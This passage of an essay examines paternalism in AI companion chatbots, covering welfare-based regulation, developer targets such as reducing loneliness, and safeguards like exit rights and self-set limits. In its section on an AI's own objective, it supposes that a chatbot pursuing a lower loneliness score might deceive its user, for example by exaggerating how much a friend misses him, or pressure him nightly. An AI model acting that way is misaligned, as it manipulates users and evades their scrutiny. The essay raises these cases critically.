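**Policy appraisal.** Suppose clubs for 10,000 lonely people would raise their life satisfaction by 0.2 points for a year. That is 2,000 WELLBYs, or £26 million at the Treasury's price. The clubs would cost £10 million, but those people would pay only £30 each for them, or £300,000 in total. The clubs therefore pass an appraisal based on life satisfaction but fail one based on willingness to pay. If the government funds them, nobody has to attend, but it overrides people's judgement of what the clubs are worth and spends their taxes on them.

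A welfare standard could be used to trigger regulation. For example, a rule might require a company to remove its chatbot's most affectionate mode if an independent trial finds that the mode makes users lonelier on average. Suppose that out of every 100 users, it makes 25 lonelier and 15 less lonely, and doesn't affect the other 60. All 100 would lose the mode, including the 15 it helps. This is Dworkin's impure paternalism, and the users who lose most may be people with nobody else to talk to.

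The rule would be easier to defend if crossing the trigger led to a warning, or turned the affectionate mode off until the user turned it back on. Regulators could also target what companies do rather than what users want. Banning chatbots from falsely telling Martin that his friends don't care about him wouldn't be paternalistic, because he never agreed to be lied to.

**A developer's product target.** Training a chatbot to maximise time spent or user approval is not usually called paternalism, but London and Heidari would call some of it exploitation. In their terms, both the paternalist and the exploiter get a person to do what someone else thinks best, but the paternalist does it for the person's good and the exploiter for somebody's material gain. Their possible cases of exploitation include social media platforms that profit from attention while damaging their users' health. A company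 that switched its target from increasing engagement to reducing loneliness might therefore be replacing exploitation with paternalism, which is only a partial improvement.

Researchers have begun to propose such targets. OpenAI took part in the 2025 trial that measured loneliness and dependence among ChatGPT users, so the company has at least studied the outcomes it would need to track. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further and calls for AI systems to actively support human flourishing. It is a research agenda and doesn't commit any of the three companies to anything.

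Laukkonen and colleagues compare AI safety with twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on illness until positive psychologists began to study what makes lives go well. They say most current safety work tries to prevent bad behaviour by AI systems, such as manipulation or help with weapons. A system can meet all those constraints and still flatter or distract its users. They think training a system towards something good might prevent such failures more reliably than fixing them one at a time.

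Laukkonen and colleagues warn against paternalism. They think a system oversteps moral limits if it has hidden values and steers its users towards them in the name of benevolence. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. They also think users who want a system that just follows instructions should be able to have one. They want many separate bodies to oversee systems that guide users, so that no single institution decides what flourishing means.

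The distinction is a good one, but consent is easy to weaken. A company might give Martin a menu with "help me see more people" and "just keep me company", and switch the first one on by default. Automatic enrolment in pensions works because many people stay with whatever their employer has chosen, and the same would probably happen here. His agreement also means less if the assistant asking for it has spent a year influencing his goals. Asking new users before their first conversation would avoid that influence, but they wouldn't yet know what they were agreeing to.

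**An AI system's own objective.** The last use is the most intrusive. A product target leaves the decisions with people at the company, who choose a design, test it and can explain it to a regulator. A chatbot that pursues lower loneliness decides for itself how to lower each user's score. It might become colder so that Martin looks elsewhere for company, or exaggerate how much an old friend misses him. In Heitzig and Potham's model, an AI agent that maximised people's power could mislead them about one another to do so, and a loneliness score gives the chatbot a similar incentive.

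Martin might never find out, so he couldn't object. Other people would also find it hard to check, because the system would treat every user differently. It would act on a guess about his values that London and Heidari expect to be unreliable. They also say that their formal conditions aren't currently meant to be automated, and they foresee ethical and technical difficulties in automating them.

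An AI system can still look after a user's interests by giving them reasons and leaving the decision to them. The chatbot could tell Martin that in January he said he wanted to see his friends every week, and that he has seen them twice since. Giving someone true information is the usual alternative to paternalism, but it stops being one if the chatbot repeats the point every evening until Martin gives in.

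### How much can safeguards do?

**Minimum thresholds** limit interference to serious cases, since a government might act only when people fall below a minimum level of welfare. Martin's case shows the weakness of this. If the government acts only when a loneliness score exceeds 3, it would ignore his rise from 2.0 to 2.6, however many people share it, but could intervene with a widower who has scored 3.1 for ten years and has never used a chatbot.

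Floors are less intrusive when they apply to what people can do instead of how they live. For example, a government could guarantee that everyone has somewhere to meet other people without checking whether they go. This fits London and Heidari's first condition, which requires only that a person could live above the minimums. But it is harder to verify that such floors are met, because capabilities are hard to observe.

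**Exit rights** let people refuse guidance, turn a feature off, or leave with their data. They are users' main protection against a company's or chatbot's idea of what is good for them. They don't protect anyone against a law, and they may not help people who depend on a product. London and Heidari point out that when someone relies on an AI system for something important, any fault in the system threatens that person's freedom or well-being. Companies that control an essential service can also extract concessions by threatening to exclude users. If all three AI companion companies in a market train towards the same target, users can't escape it by switching between them.

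An exit right protects people from paternalism only if it works in both directions. Martin must be able to leave a chatbot designed to improve him for one designed only to please him. Anyone who finds that unacceptable is a strong paternalist about companions and should defend that position openly.

Limits that people set for themselves make exit more complicated. Suppose Martin asks the chatbot on Sunday to stop at nine each evening, and on Thursday at nine he tells it to carry on. Obeying him would make the limit pointless, but refusing would override what he wants now in favour of what he wanted four days ago. A sensible compromise is to let him cancel the limit, with the cancellation taking effect a day later. This gives his Sunday decision some force without binding him for ever, and he could choose the length of the delay himself.

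**Public choice of indicators** suits uses where everyone must share one list. A country can publish only so many headline statistics, and a treasury needs a common method for comparing a club with a road. Citizens can reasonably choose both by debate and vote, provided they can revise their choices and AI assistants haven't supplied most of the arguments. A companion chatbot doesn't need a common list, because it can pursue different goals for different people. Putting the goals of Martin's chatbot to a vote would override him needlessly, because the company could ask him.

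Voting and asking both become less reliable if companions have already changed people's values. One precaution is to record what people say they want from a companion before they start using it and show them the record a year later. Martin might read his old answer and decide that he has lost something, or that he was wrong then and is right now. If he decides he is right now, none of these safeguards would give anyone the authority to tell him otherwise.
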